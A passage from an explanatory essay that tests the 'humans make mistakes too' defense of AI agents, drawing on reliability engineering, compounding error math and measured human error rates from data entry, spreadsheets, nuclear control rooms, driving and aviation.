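# How reliable AI agents need to be: human error rates, unavoidable faults in hardware and software, and the choice of baseline

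## The argument and what reliability means

An AI agent is a system built on a language model. It uses tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line to carry out a task in several steps. A chatbot can explain an airline's refund policy, while an agent can also look up the booking, check it against the policy and send the money. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and do routine office work, and the agents get some of that work wrong. How much error a company or the public should accept is a question about reliability, which engineers had studied for decades before anyone built a language model.

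People who defend agents have a stock reply to complaints about mistakes. Humans make mistakes too, they say, and no computer is perfect, since even a cosmic ray (a fast particle from space) can flip a bit in memory, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People err at measurable rates on many tasks.
2. No hardware or software is free of faults.
3. So no worker or machine has ever met a standard of perfection.
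4. Therefore people should judge a deployed agent against the realistic alternative to it.

### Who makes the argument, and where it may fail

Some of the argument's defenders have a commercial interest in it. Fin, which makes a customer-service agent, complains in *Why do we expect our AI products to be flawless?* that many customers hold the agent to a much higher standard than their own staff, and call it slow and error-prone even where it is faster and more often right. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suspects that models "hallucinate" (state falsehoods with confidence) less than people do, though in more surprising ways (Business Today, 2025). The argument also comes from commentators such as Miessler, who observes in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans* that human experts disagree with one another and, over time, with themselves,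 and that nobody seems to mind.

The business professor Ethan Mollick advocates step 4 in *The Best Available Human Standard*, where he proposes asking whether the best available AI would do a job better than the best human available to help. McNeilly asks much the same question in *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, but exempts air safety and nuclear power, where he thinks people must aim as close to perfection as they can. Nothing in the four steps explains this large exemption.

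One reader made nearly the whole argument in a comment on *New Paper*, a blog post by the Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announcing a study of agent reliability. Few complex human systems do consistently better than 80 to 85%, the reader wrote, pointing to late deliveries and delayed product launches but giving no source for the figure. Even software with 99.999% uptime is down for some minutes each year. The reader concluded that agents will be useful in practice once the business processes around them beat such figures, and that no single agent has to be flawless. Another reader in the same thread answered "not like this they don't" to the defense that "humans make mistakes, too", which they had evidently heard many times.

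Premise 2 is the easiest to defend. Gwern's *On the Unreliability of Programs* lists the ways a line of code that only checks whether x + x equals 2x can go wrong. The number may be too large for the space the programming language gives it. The compiler, which translates the code for the machine, may have removed the check as pointless. The processor may be one of the rare ones that sometimes add incorrectly, or a cosmic ray may strike it during the sum. Gwern has never written a line of code that seemed to have less than a one-in-trillions chance of being wrong in some important way.

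The argument may still fail in two places. The first is the factual support for premise 1. People constantly make mistakes in small things, but they also handle live ammunition, candles and mountain paths with very few deaths, and *Humans are very reliable agents* bases its case on such records. If people are far more reliable at the tasks that matter than the stock reply suggests, comparing the agent with them will not make it look much better.

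The other is the step from 2 and 3 to 4. Premises 2 and 3 hold equally for a computer that fails once in a thousand years and one that fails within hours. They rule out only a standard of zero errors. Other standards remain possible, including fixed limits such as the one used in aviation certification, which is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Comparison with the realistic alternative is another possible standard, but it needs its own argument. It also requires specifying the alternative, which could be an average worker, a careful one, a worker whose colleague checks the result, or ordinary software.

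The computer scientists Hal Abelson and Gerald Sussman make a sound version of the cosmic ray argument in an older textbook passage that Gwern quotes. They defend a quick test for prime numbers that certain rare numbers can fool. For very large numbers picked at random, they write, the chance of meeting one of these is smaller than the chance that cosmic radiation causes the computer to make an error while running a correct method. The argument works because it compares the two rates and the flaw they excuse has the lower one. Anyone who excuses an agent's mistakes by pointing to cosmic rays needs to make the same comparison.

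### Faults, failures and reliability

Premise 2 is about faults, but users suffer from failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is a standard source for these terms. It defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and a fault as the known or supposed cause. For example, a wrong limit for group bookings, typed into the policy file of an airline's refund agent, is a fault that can lie dormant for months. The failure occurs when a group asks for its money back and gets the wrong sum. Many faults never cause a failure, so a machine can contain many of them and still run for years without failing.

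(The word "error" causes some confusion here. Avižienis and colleagues keep it for the stage in between, when something inside the system is already wrong but may not yet show outside. In studies of people, and in most talk about agents, an error is simply a wrong action or a wrong output, and "error rate" has that meaning.)

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, for a stated task or length of time, under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton study, explains why each part of that definition is hard to apply to agents. For example, an airline agent might change a booking correctly but skip the identity check because the caller offered the booking number. If the caller was genuine and got what they wanted, whether the agent failed depends on whether "what is required" includes the check.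 The conditions are also hard to state, because nobody can list in advance the web pages and instructions an agent will meet, and people keep changing the software around it.

Rabanser and colleagues respond by measuring a wider set of properties: whether an agent gives the same result on repeated runs, whether it copes with rephrased instructions and broken tools, whether its stated confidence matches its record, and how severe its rule violations are. Their blog post compares this to what people mean by a reliable coworker, which is more than someone who is usually right. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stay closer to the classical definition. They hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a range of operating conditions and evidence. Without these, a buyer learns very little from hearing that an agent is "95% reliable".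 They add that the evidence may lapse when somebody changes the model, the prompt or a tool.

### Error rates and their opportunities

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. The opportunity can be a keystroke, a form, a task, an hour or a mile, and the choice greatly affects the rate.

The same person doing the same work has different reliability figures per keystroke, per form, and per year. A hypothetical clerk copies paper forms into a database. Each form takes 200 keystrokes, and one keystroke in 10,000 is wrong and never corrected. The clerk is right on 99.99% of keystrokes but only about 98% of forms, because any of the 200 keystrokes can spoil a form. At 50 forms a day and 220 working days, the clerk makes 2.2 million keystrokes a year, gets about 220 of them wrong, and has practically no chance of a faultless year.

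Now suppose that an agent gets 99% of the forms right. Out of the same number of forms, it spoils about half as many as the clerk does. Comparing the agent's 99% with the clerk's 220 mistakes a year, as a salesman might, or with the clerk's 99.99%, as a sceptic might, is worthless because neither of the clerk's figures is a rate per form.

The same mistake is possible with real data. Companies that test self-driving cars in California report each time a car drops out of autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues reanalyzed 479 of these reports from four companies and found that ranking the companies by number of events gave a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

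Engineers often state high reliability in "nines". Two nines is 99%, three is 99.9%, and each further nine means a tenth as many failures. The clerk's accuracy is four nines per keystroke and not quite two per form. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents need three to five nines of accuracy before reliability stops being an issue in high-stakes, unsupervised work, and they expect each new nine to be about as hard to reach as the one before. They have measured many agents, but they admit that these judgements may turn out wrong.

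A reliability figure given in nines, like any other rate, needs to specify what it is a fraction of. The 99.999% uptime in the reader's comment, or "five nines", is a fraction of time and allows about five minutes of downtime a year. It measures availability, which is a system's readiness to give service. A server can be up all year and still answer every tenth question wrongly, so the uptime figure has no bearing on how often an agent can be allowed to give a wrong answer.

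### Severity

An error rate also leaves out severity, which is how much harm an error does if nobody catches it. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks but would not be worth the same to a buyer. One occasionally misnames a folder, which takes a few seconds to fix. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, and once overwrote a configuration file that engineers then spent hours rebuilding.

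The simplest measure of risk, given by Pan and colleagues, multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity. They add that the severity of ag failures is often very uneven, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. An average can hide the catastrophic ones, so Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall score.

In *It's time to be right*, Marc Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, sorts agents by how often they produce defects and how serious those defects are. He considers frequent but trivial defects fine for summarising an email about a soccer league. Rare but serious defects, he says, restrict an agent mostly to experts, who can find and understand them. He expects the rate of defects to limit the market for agents more than their capabilities do. Severity also matters for premise 1, because two workers with the same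 error rate may do very different amounts of damage. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) accept that everyone makes mistakes every day, but they object to treating human and AI mistakes alike.

### Errors over many steps

Most work that people give agents consists of a series of steps, and small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p*. If errors are independent and nobody repairs a failed step, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would then complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

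| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine of reliability per step lets the agent take on a task ten times as long with the same chance of finishing it. So an agent can look excellent in a short demonstration and then fail most of a long job.

The formula assumes two things, and real agents often violate both. The first is that nobody repairs a failed step. Brooker describes agents as feedback loops, which can do much better than the model inside them because they see the result of a step and can try again. If an agent notices and fixes nine in ten of its failed steps, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. However, agents don't always notice their failures. When Brooker asked one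 to draw a particular statistical curve, it needed five attempts and insisted each time that he had the shape wrong, so the repair came from Brooker, who knew the right shape.

The second condition is that errors are independent. Suppose the refund agent handles 100 refunds a day and gets one in 100 wrong on average. If the errors are independent, each refund has a 1% chance of being wrong regardless of the others, and only 37% of days pass without a mistake. If the errors share a cause, they are correlated. For example, the agent might load an outdated policy file on one morning in 100 and get every refund wrong that day. The average is still one in 100, but 99% of days have no mistakes, and on the remaining day all 100 customers get the wrong amount.

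The difference matters even more if the airline adds a second agent that reviews every refund and misses one wrong refund in 100. If its misses are independent of the first agent's errors, a wrong refund gets through only once in 10,000 refunds. If it reads the same outdated file, it approves all 100 wrong refunds. Two copies of the same model may be closer to the second case. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, and they advise against multiplying the reliabilities of separate agents unless there is evidence that their failures are independent.

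## How often people make mistakes

Premise 1 of the argument is that people make mistakes at measurable rates on many tasks. Some of the best figures come from copying data, because each field on a form is one opportunity for error and the original document shows the correct entry.

### Copying data

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviews 93 papers from 1978 to 2008 that reported how accurately clinical study staff handled data. It gives an average error rate for each of four methods, calculated after removing outliers. The interval in the last column probably contains the true average.

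| Method | What happens | Errors per field | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record abstraction | Someone reads a patient's record and picks out the values the study needs | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% |
| Optical scanning | Software reads a paper form | 0.74% | 0.21% to 1.60% |
| Single entry | One person types in a structured form | 0.29% | 0.24% to 0.35% |
| Double entry | Two people type in the same form separately and a third settles any differences | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.20% |

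On average, abstraction produces errors more than 20 times as often as typing from a structured form. A typist only has to copy what is in the box, but an abstractor may have to find a blood pressure in a doctor's notes and decide which of three readings the study wants. Error rates in individual abstraction studies ranged from 0.7% to 28%.

An error rate of 0.29% sounds small. On a form with 100 fields, though, the chance that a single typist gets every field right is 0.9971¹⁰⁰, or about 75%, so about one form in four contains at least one mistake. Double entry brings this down to about 13%, a much smaller gain than two typists with independent errors would achieve. With abstraction, a faultless form of that length almost never happens, and the average one has six or seven wrong values. (These figures assume independent errors, which a few forms with terrible handwriting would upset.)

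Garza and colleagues warn that different ways of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more. One team counts a date as wrong unless it matches exactly, while another accepts a difference of several days. Some teams include blank fields in the denominator and others leave them out. A value typed once may count several times if the software copied it to several places. The gap between single and double entry is only about twofold, so counting rules could account for much of it, but they can't account for the gap between typing and abstraction.

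The true rates were probably higher than the published ones. Garza and colleagues expect that teams with low error rates were more likely to report them, and that teams tended to choose counting rules that made their data look good. However, software now checks many entries as people type them, which probably lowers the abstraction rate today. The papers are also weak as experiments, because only eight compared methods in the same setting or had any other comparator.

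### Writing, calculating and programming

Most office work needs more thought than typing does. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) puts the error rate for simple but nontrivial thinking, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of a program, at 1% to 5%. The paper also reports that researchers in different fields noticed in the 1980s that error rates in their fields were nearly identical for tasks of similar difficulty.

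Much of the evidence comes from code inspections, in which colleagues read a program and record the faults they find. More than 6,000 inspections in industry found 1.9 faults per 100 lines. The rate was 2.0 in a national software quality study in the US, 3.2 in about 2,500 inspections at Cisco, and 3.7 in a count over 2.5 million lines at AT&T. Error rates in spreadsheets are similar. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets alone and got an average of 3.9% of the cells wrong.

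These figures are strikingly close together, given how freely each company can define a fault. They probably underestimate how often programmers make mistakes, because inspectors miss some faults. They are also fairly old (AT&T's dates from 1986 and Cisco's from 2006), so they describe programmers who had weaker tools.

In an earlier paper, Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, sorted error rates by the size of the unit:

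- People get 0.2% to 0.5% of mechanical actions wrong, such as typing a word or clicking on a cell.
- They get 2% to 5% of sentences, lines of code or spreadsheet formulas wrong.
- Practically every whole document, program module or spreadsheet contains an error.

The third level follows from the second because errors compound, as they do in an agent's long tasks. If someone gets 98% of formulas right, a spreadsheet with 100 separate formulas has an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong formula. This prediction fits the evidence well. Auditors and other inspectors spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets in actual use and found errors in 94% of them.

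Panko puts document-level accuracy at 0%, which is too low for short documents. At 98% accuracy per sentence, a 20-sentence memo has a 67% chance of containing no errors. Panko's lowest level is also slightly imprecise because it covers both characters and words, and a typist has several chances to make a mistake in each word.

Practice has a limited effect on error rates. Panko cites a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann, written for the US nuclear regulator, in which workers with less than six months' experience in a task make at most twice as many errors as those with more. After about six months, the rate hardly falls. People who defend AI agents are therefore right that even experienced professionals make mistakes in routine work, at least when counting errors nobody has yet tried to catch.

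### How engineers estimate a human error probability

Nobody has counted errors for most of the tasks that worry safety engineers. Emergencies at a plant, for example, are usually too rare to show how often an operator opens the wrong valve during one. Engineers therefore estimate a human error probability, the chance that a person gets a given task wrong on one attempt. The practice grew out of the risk assessments of the American nuclear programme in the 1960s. In Swain and Guttmann's method, an analyst breaks a task into small steps, looks up a probability for each in their handbook, adjusts it for the working conditions and combines the results.

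A quicker method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the engineer J. C. Williams proposed in 1985. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), a survey for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that the nuclear, chemical, aviation, rail and medical industries have used it. The assessor first decides which of nine general types a task belongs to. Each type has a nominal value, which is the error probability under good conditions. The table below shows seven of the nine values, as listed in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021).

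| Type of task | Nominal error probability |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| Complex, needing a lot of understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple, but done fast or with little attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, well practised and rapid, needing little skill | 0.02 |
| Changing or restoring the state of a system by following a procedure, with some checking | 0.003 |
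| Completely familiar and well designed, done many times a day by skilled and motivated people with time to correct slips | 0.0004 |
| Responding to a system's commands with help from an automated supervisor that interprets its state | 0.00002 |

Real conditions are often worse than this. HEART therefore includes a list of 38 adverse conditions, each with a maximum effect *E*, the largest factor by which it can multiply the error probability. Unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation has an *E* of 17, a shortage of time to notice and correct errors 11, inexperience 3 and low morale only 1.2. The assessor judges what share *P* of each condition is present, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

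human error probability = nominal value × [(*E*₁ − 1)*P*₁ + 1] × [(*E*₂ − 1)*P*₂ + 1] × …

A condition multiplies the probability by *E* if it is fully present (*P* = 1) and leaves it unchanged if it is absent (*P* = 0).

An airline clerk who processes simple refunds, for example, does routine, rapid work, so the nominal value is 0.02, or one error in 50 refunds. On a busy day the clerk has too little time to check each refund, and the assessor puts the share of time pressure at 0.4. The factor is then (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the error probability rises to 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, or one error in ten refunds.

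Several conditions together can make a safe task dangerous. In an example from Bell and Holroyd, someone follows a procedure to restore a system, a task with a nominal error probability of 0.003. The person is somewhat inexperienced (a factor of 1.8), has to use a technique opposite to the one they learned (6), and misjudges the risk (3.4). Multiplying the nominal probability by these factors gives 0.11, about 37 times the nominal value. If the product exceeds 1, the assessor treats failure as certain.

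### Fatigue, time of day and distraction

Williams chose the original multipliers when there was no public internet and no easily searchable database. Thirty years later, Bell and Williams (2016) revisited them in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. They went through about 25,000 papers and kept only 180. Each study had to have at least ten participants per condition, use participants who resembled the working population, and count actual errors, which ruled out studies that measured only reaction times.

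They found that every 24 hours without sleep multiplies errors by about 1.2, so two days awake would multiply them by 1.44. (They also call this a 20% loss of reliability, which could mean a much larger increase in errors, but 1.2 is the multiplier they propose.) Time of day has a larger effect. People make about 2.4 times as many errors at around 3 a.m., when they are least reliable, as at around 4 p.m., when they are most reliable. If the two effects multiply, as they do in HEART, a nurse at 3 a.m. who has been awake for 24 hours would make almost three times as many errors as a rested colleague at 4 p.m.

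Distraction and interruptions multiply errors by two to four. This slightly surprised Bell and Williams, who had expected a far larger effect, perhaps several orders of magnitude. Time pressure remains one of the worst conditions, multiplying errors by about 11, while boredom multiplies them by only about 1.4.

These multipliers are estimates of the worst case, so they don't apply in full to every tired or hurried person. The evidence behind them is also uneven. Bell and Williams left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, either because new studies supported the old value or because they found nothing to challenge it. For emotional stress they found only a few quantitative studies, and raised the multiplier from 1.3 to 2 as a precaution. Swain and Guttmann's handbook treats stress as much more harmful. In the version that Panko reproduces, moderately high stress doubles experienced workers'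 errors on step-by-step tasks and multiplies them by five on tasks that need diagnosis and decisions. It multiplies novices' errors on diagnosis and decision tasks by ten. Very low stress also doubles the error rate, presumably because people stop paying attention.

Equipment can affect error rates as much as the state of the person using it. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft database by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes an experiment in which experienced technicians measured voltage and resistance. With digital meters, their error rate was 4.45% before noon and 5.74% in the afternoon. With analog meters, it was 11.07% and 13.7%. The error rate was more than twice as high with analog meters as with digital ones, but less than a third higher in the afternoon than before noon. In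 another study, nuclear operators who had to check several values at once made errors 20% of the time on conventional displays and 11% on displays that showed trends and ranges as graphics.

### Errors in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear operators train in full-size replicas of their control rooms, where researchers can count both errors and opportunities for error. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) reports such counts from South Korea. The main set comes from 165 training sessions between 2017 and 2019, in which licensed crews handled leaks, power failures and other emergencies. For tasks that involve giving instructions and moving through procedures, Park and colleagues used data from older, analog control rooms.

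In total, the operators made 189 errors in 31,962 opportunities, or about 0.6%. The rate for individual tasks varied enormously:

- Comparing a reading with another value or a limit went wrong once in 6,930 attempts (0.014%).
- Checking the state of an indicator, for example whether a valve was closed, went wrong 19 times in 9,572 (0.2%).
- Operating a simple control, such as closing a valve, went wrong 37 times in 2,762 (1.3%).
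- Continuously controlling a process, such as cooling the reactor, went wrong 29 times in 556 (5.2%).
- Supervisors telling a colleague to operate something made 53 errors in 830 instructions (6.4%), mostly by leaving the instruction out.

The last of these rates is more than 400 times the first, although all the people were trained professionals in the same line of work. Operators made no errors on some tasks, but their error rate on those tasks isn't necessarily zero. For example, they read a simple value correctly in all 334 attempts, but Park and colleagues still estimate an error probability of about 0.15%, with an upper bound of 0.57%, because 334 attempts are too few to rule out such rates.

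The same report has data from two simplified simulators, on which 36 licensed operators and 36 nuclear engineering students each worked alone. Expertise reduced errors on both, but how much depended on the simulator. On the more realistic one, students made errors in 0.95% of opportunities and operators in 0.30%. On the simpler one, the rates were 0.94% for students and 0.65% for operators.

The results for continuous control are odder. Licensed operators made errors in 15 of 43 attempts on the simplest simulator (35%), 1 of 128 on the more realistic one (0.8%), and 5.2% of attempts in the full-size control rooms. The scenarios and interfaces differed, and the crews in the full-size rooms could help one another. Still, the rates differ by a factor of more than 40 within one profession and one category of task. Knowing a person's job and the general type of task is often not enough to predict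 their error rate.

Most of these errors would not have caused an accident in a real plant, partly because operators and their colleagues corrected some of them. In the digital control rooms, for example, they corrected 15 of the 27 errors in gathering information.

### How far to trust the estimates

Measured error rates have their problems, but they are based on counts, whereas HEART and similar methods rely heavily on judgement. In *Human Reliability Analysis*, French, Bedford and colleagues (2011) consider these methods too poor to produce the valid probabilities that regulators expect. They argue that the methods suit simple tasks done in a fixed order, whereas serious failures often begin with a strategic decision or the response to an unforeseen event. Human behaviour also links failures that the calculations treat as independent. At Chernobyl, for instance, pressure to finish an experiment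 on time led operators to compromise several safety barriers at once.

French and colleagues also point out that designers often want failure rates below one in ten million. They doubt that any sensible manager would claim to predict how people will behave even 95% of the time. They don't want to abandon the methods, though. They think the methods are most useful for improving designs, which requires only a rough ranking of where people are likely to go wrong.

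The American regulator's own researchers accept part of the criticism. Xing and colleagues write that many conventional methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty has at times been large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. Their database is an attempt to fix this. The NRC published the finished version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January, and its *Research Information Letters* (2025) include a handbook of human error from July.

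A study of nurses shows how much can depend on the very first step of HEART. Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, asked eight experienced nurses to classify the task of giving intravenous medicines in a busy intensive care unit for newborns. The nurses settled on the completely familiar, well-designed type. Some of them had preferred the complex type, because staff on such a ward may not have time to correct an error and are not always highly motivated. In the table above, the two types differ by a factor of 400. (The nurses used a revised table that puts the familiar type at 0.002, five times the older value.)

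Bell and Holroyd add that an assessor can count the same problem twice, because some adverse conditions are already part of the task descriptions. This may have happened in the refund example, where the task type already includes rapid work and the calculation then multiplies by five for lack of time. The result also depends on the share *P* that the assessor chooses. If the assessor had set time pressure at 0.2 instead of 0.4, the answer would have been 6%, and at 0.8 it would have been 18%.

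Tests against known error probabilities give HEART some support. In the largest test that Bell and Holroyd describe, Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to estimate the error probabilities of 30 tasks without showing them the known true values. Ten used HEART, ten used Swain and Guttmann's method and ten used a third method. The estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true values, and no method clearly beat the others. Bell and Holroyd report that two further studies had similar results.

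This is evidence that the methods can separate risky tasks from safe ones. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because they could correlate perfectly with the true values and still all be ten times too high. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues cite an average precision of 72% from the same test, but don't explain how close an estimate had to be to count as precise. Kirwan and colleagues also found that practitioners had room to be more consistent with one another, which fits the nurses' disagreement.

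The Korean data also allow a rough check of SPAR-H, a simplified method for American nuclear plants. SPAR-H starts from an error rate of 0.1% for carrying out an action and 1% for diagnosing a situation. In the Korean simulators the order was reversed. Operating a simple control went wrong 1.3% of the time, while crews misjudged the overall state of the plant only once in 197 attempts, or about 0.5%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since SPAR-H would raise its starting rates for an emergency, crews worked out the state of the plant together, and one diagnostic error is very little evidence. But it suggests that even the ranking of error rates can be wrong outside the conditions in which it has been tested.

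The tables therefore seem good enough to show that a rushed or unfamiliar task is much riskier than a calm and familiar one. But they can't show whether an agent that errs 3% of the time makes fewer errors than a clerk whose estimated rate is 5%, because that requires counting the clerk's actual errors.

### No single human error rate

HEART's nominal error probabilities range from 0.55 to 0.00002, a factor of 27,500, before any adjustment for adverse conditions. The lowest value is for a person with automated help. Excluding that value, the range is a factor of about 1,000. The error rates counted in simulators, which don't depend on anyone's judgement of *E* or *P*, still range from 35% to 0.014%. A human error rate is therefore meaningful only for a specified task and conditions.

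Premise 1 is true, but it is too vague to excuse any particular agent's errors. An agent that gets 1% of the fields in a medical database wrong has less than a sixth of the average error rate of people who abstract medical records, but more than three times the rate of people who type in data from completed forms.

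## Why frequent human mistakes cause few accidents

People get a few percent of their formulas and lines of code wrong, yet most drive for decades without killing anyone. Alyssa Vance's 2022 post *Humans are very reliable agents* uses this driving record to make the strongest case against premise 1. Vance argues that although people make mistakes, they hardly ever make fatal ones, and that a machine has to match this record before it can take over the work.

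### Ten nines behind the wheel

About one person dies in traffic for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion, or a reliability of 99.99999999% per decision. (Vance's published figure has one nine too many.) Before the pandemic, airlines flew about 40 million flights a year and had a handful of fatal crashes. If each flight gives the pilot 100 chances to crash the plane, and four planes crash a year, pilots make one fatal mistake in a billion chances, a reliability of 99.9999999%.

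Other estimates need bolder assumptions. Cosmetic surgery on healthy patients kills about one in 300,000, so if a surgeon has 200 chances to kill the patient in each operation, one chance in 60 million ends in death. McDonald's serves 70 million people a day, and about once a year the news reports that an employee has racially abused a customer. Vance assumes that the press reports a tenth of such incidents, which gives one per 2.5 billion customers served. Vance calls all these figures rough, but is confident that any reasonable version of the calculations would show people to be many orders of magnitude more reliable than the AI of the time.

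The AI models that Vance compared with drivers in 2022 are now outdated. They were models that read handwritten digits with 99.9% accuracy and a text generator that the research group Redwood had made about 99.997% reliable. One reader objected at the time that classifying things correctly is a different achievement from avoiding catastrophe. Misreading a digit doesn't kill anyone, so a fair comparison would count all of the driver's misjudgements, or only the model's fatal ones.

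### The readers' objections

Another reader objected to the assumption of 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because drivers make many more decisions than that and can correct most of the wrong ones with the next. Leonard Evans's book *Traffic Safety*, on the website Science Serving Society, similarly describes driving as a loop in which the driver turns the wheel, sees what the car does and adjusts. The number of nines depends on the unit, as with the clerk's keystrokes and forms. Drivers have eight nines per mile, which is the only measured figure, and would have twelve per decision if they made 10,000 decisions per mile.

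The American Automobile Association's *A report of driving errors made by 10,860 licensed drivers* (1965) lists 143,695 errors, or one every 0.4 miles. If drivers do make 100 decisions per mile, these drivers got 2.5% of them wrong, which is close to the error rate for writing spreadsheet formulas. The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a driving error, but no plausible definition would bring it anywhere near one in 10 billion.

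Several readers credited engineers, who have spent a century designing roads and vehicles around human mistakes. One reader mentioned tests in which drivers steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because it was easier to make an extreme movement by accident. The history of road deaths also supports this objection. Sports Illustrated's *Imperiled Freedom of the Open Road* (1962) gives a rate of 12 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1941 and 5.1 two decades later, compared with about 1 in Vance's estimate. More careful driving probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The magazine pointed to better roads and cars, quicker action against the worst drivers, and better hospital care, though it warned that the rate shows little more than a broad national trend.

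So the work of engineers, police and doctors may account for about one of the nines, a tenfold drop in deaths per mile, since 1941. Drivers then already covered more than 8 million miles per death, but they too had roads and cars designed for people, so nobody knows how safely they would have driven without that help.

Another objection is that the examples of human reliability are selected, because a job that people couldn't do reliably would not exist, or would exist in a less demanding form. Surgery, for example, was much deadlier before surgeons improved their tools, procedures and training. This is a good reason to doubt that people are reliable in general, but a weaker reason to discount their record in the jobs that companies want to give to agents, since people do those jobs reliably enough for them to exist.

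Some readers thought Vance's figure was too low because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or while texting, and a rested, attentive driver does much better. Another reader replied that the average is the right standard if machines replace all drivers, but that a robotaxi mostly replaces taxi drivers, who are probably sober. Whichever standard is right, the objection doesn't support excusing a machine's errors on the grounds that people make them too.

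The best answer to the points about engineering and selection came from a reader who doubted that the source of the reliability matters. Even if people are reliable only within a framework of knowledge and procedures, the reader argued, replacing them with an AI that can't use that framework makes the results worse. This seems right for any decision about replacement. An airline that replaces a clerk with an agent usually keeps its booking system, rules and customers, so it should care about the results in that setting. The airline could also redesign the work around the agent's mistakes, as engineers did for drivers. Until it does, the agent relies on safeguards that people designed for human errors.

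### From slips to harm

Panko's error rates and Vance's nines can both be right because they count different events. Panko counts slips, meaning any wrong action, whereas Vance counts only deaths. A simple formula connects the two:

harm rate = slip rate × share not caught × share of uncaught slips that do damage

Suppose an airline clerk makes a slip in one refund in 50. The clerk or a colleague catches 90% of the slips, and one in ten of the rest costs someone a serious sum. Serious harm therefore occurs in 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002 of refunds, or one in 5,000. The airline then brings in an agent that makes a slip in one refund in 100, and drops the colleague's check. Half of the agent's slips get through, and one in five of those is serious, because the agent sometimes refunds a whole group instead of one passenger. Serious harm now occurs in 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001 of refunds, or one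 in 1,000, which is five times the clerk's rate even though the agent makes half as many slips.

Aviation has real figures for the first two factors. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, summarise 4,532 ordinary airline flights on which trained observers sat in the cockpit. The crews made 13,675 errors, or about three per flight, and either missed or did nothing about roughly 45% of them. Vance's estimate implies one fatal crash in 10 million flights. For the formula to give that result, only about one uncaught error in 14 million can end in a fatal crash. (This blames every crash on an uncaught error by the crew, so the true share is even smaller.)

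Less serious trouble is far more common. About 19% of the errors led directly to what Merritt and Klinect call an "undesired aircraft state", such as a wrong speed, altitude or system setting that clearly reduces the safety margin. This happened on about a third of flights.

Road figures show a similar pattern, although they come from different decades. Evans's figures, also on Science Serving Society, imply that the average American driver crashes about once in 170,000 miles. Drivers making the Automobile Association's 2.5 errors per mile would therefore crash once per roughly 400,000 errors and, at the death rate of the early 1960s, there would be one death per about 50 million errors.

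### What pilots catch, and what happens to the rest

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) contains the most detailed count of pilots' slips. Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 flights from the cockpit's spare seat and tried to record every departure from procedure, however small. He recorded 899, or about 15 per flight. Merritt and Klinect's observers recorded a fifth as many per flight, probably in part because they ignored more of the trivial ones. Even 15 is few compared with the number of opportunities for error. One airline's checklists alone contained 197 items, each of which a crew could get wrong in several ways, and Dismukes and Berman estimated that crews erred on well under 1% of opportunities.

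The crews corrected only 18% of the deviations, a result that Dismukes and Berman call disquieting. They cite correction rates of 36% from an earlier study of ordinary flights and 63% from a simulator. The other pilot caught 63% of the deviations that were caught, the pilot who had made the deviation caught 17%, and an outsider such as an air traffic controller caught 19%.

Crews caught some types of deviation far more often than others. They caught 14 of 18 errors with the autopilot's control panel and 25 of 33 failures to coordinate with air traffic control, but only 12 of 211 late or missing callouts and 1 of 113 skipped verifications. Pilots may notice errors more easily when the effects are visible, and they may let a colleague's harmless lapse pass to avoid conflict. The last factor in the formula covers only uncaught slips because, if people mostly catch the dangerous ones, the slips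 that remain are milder than average.

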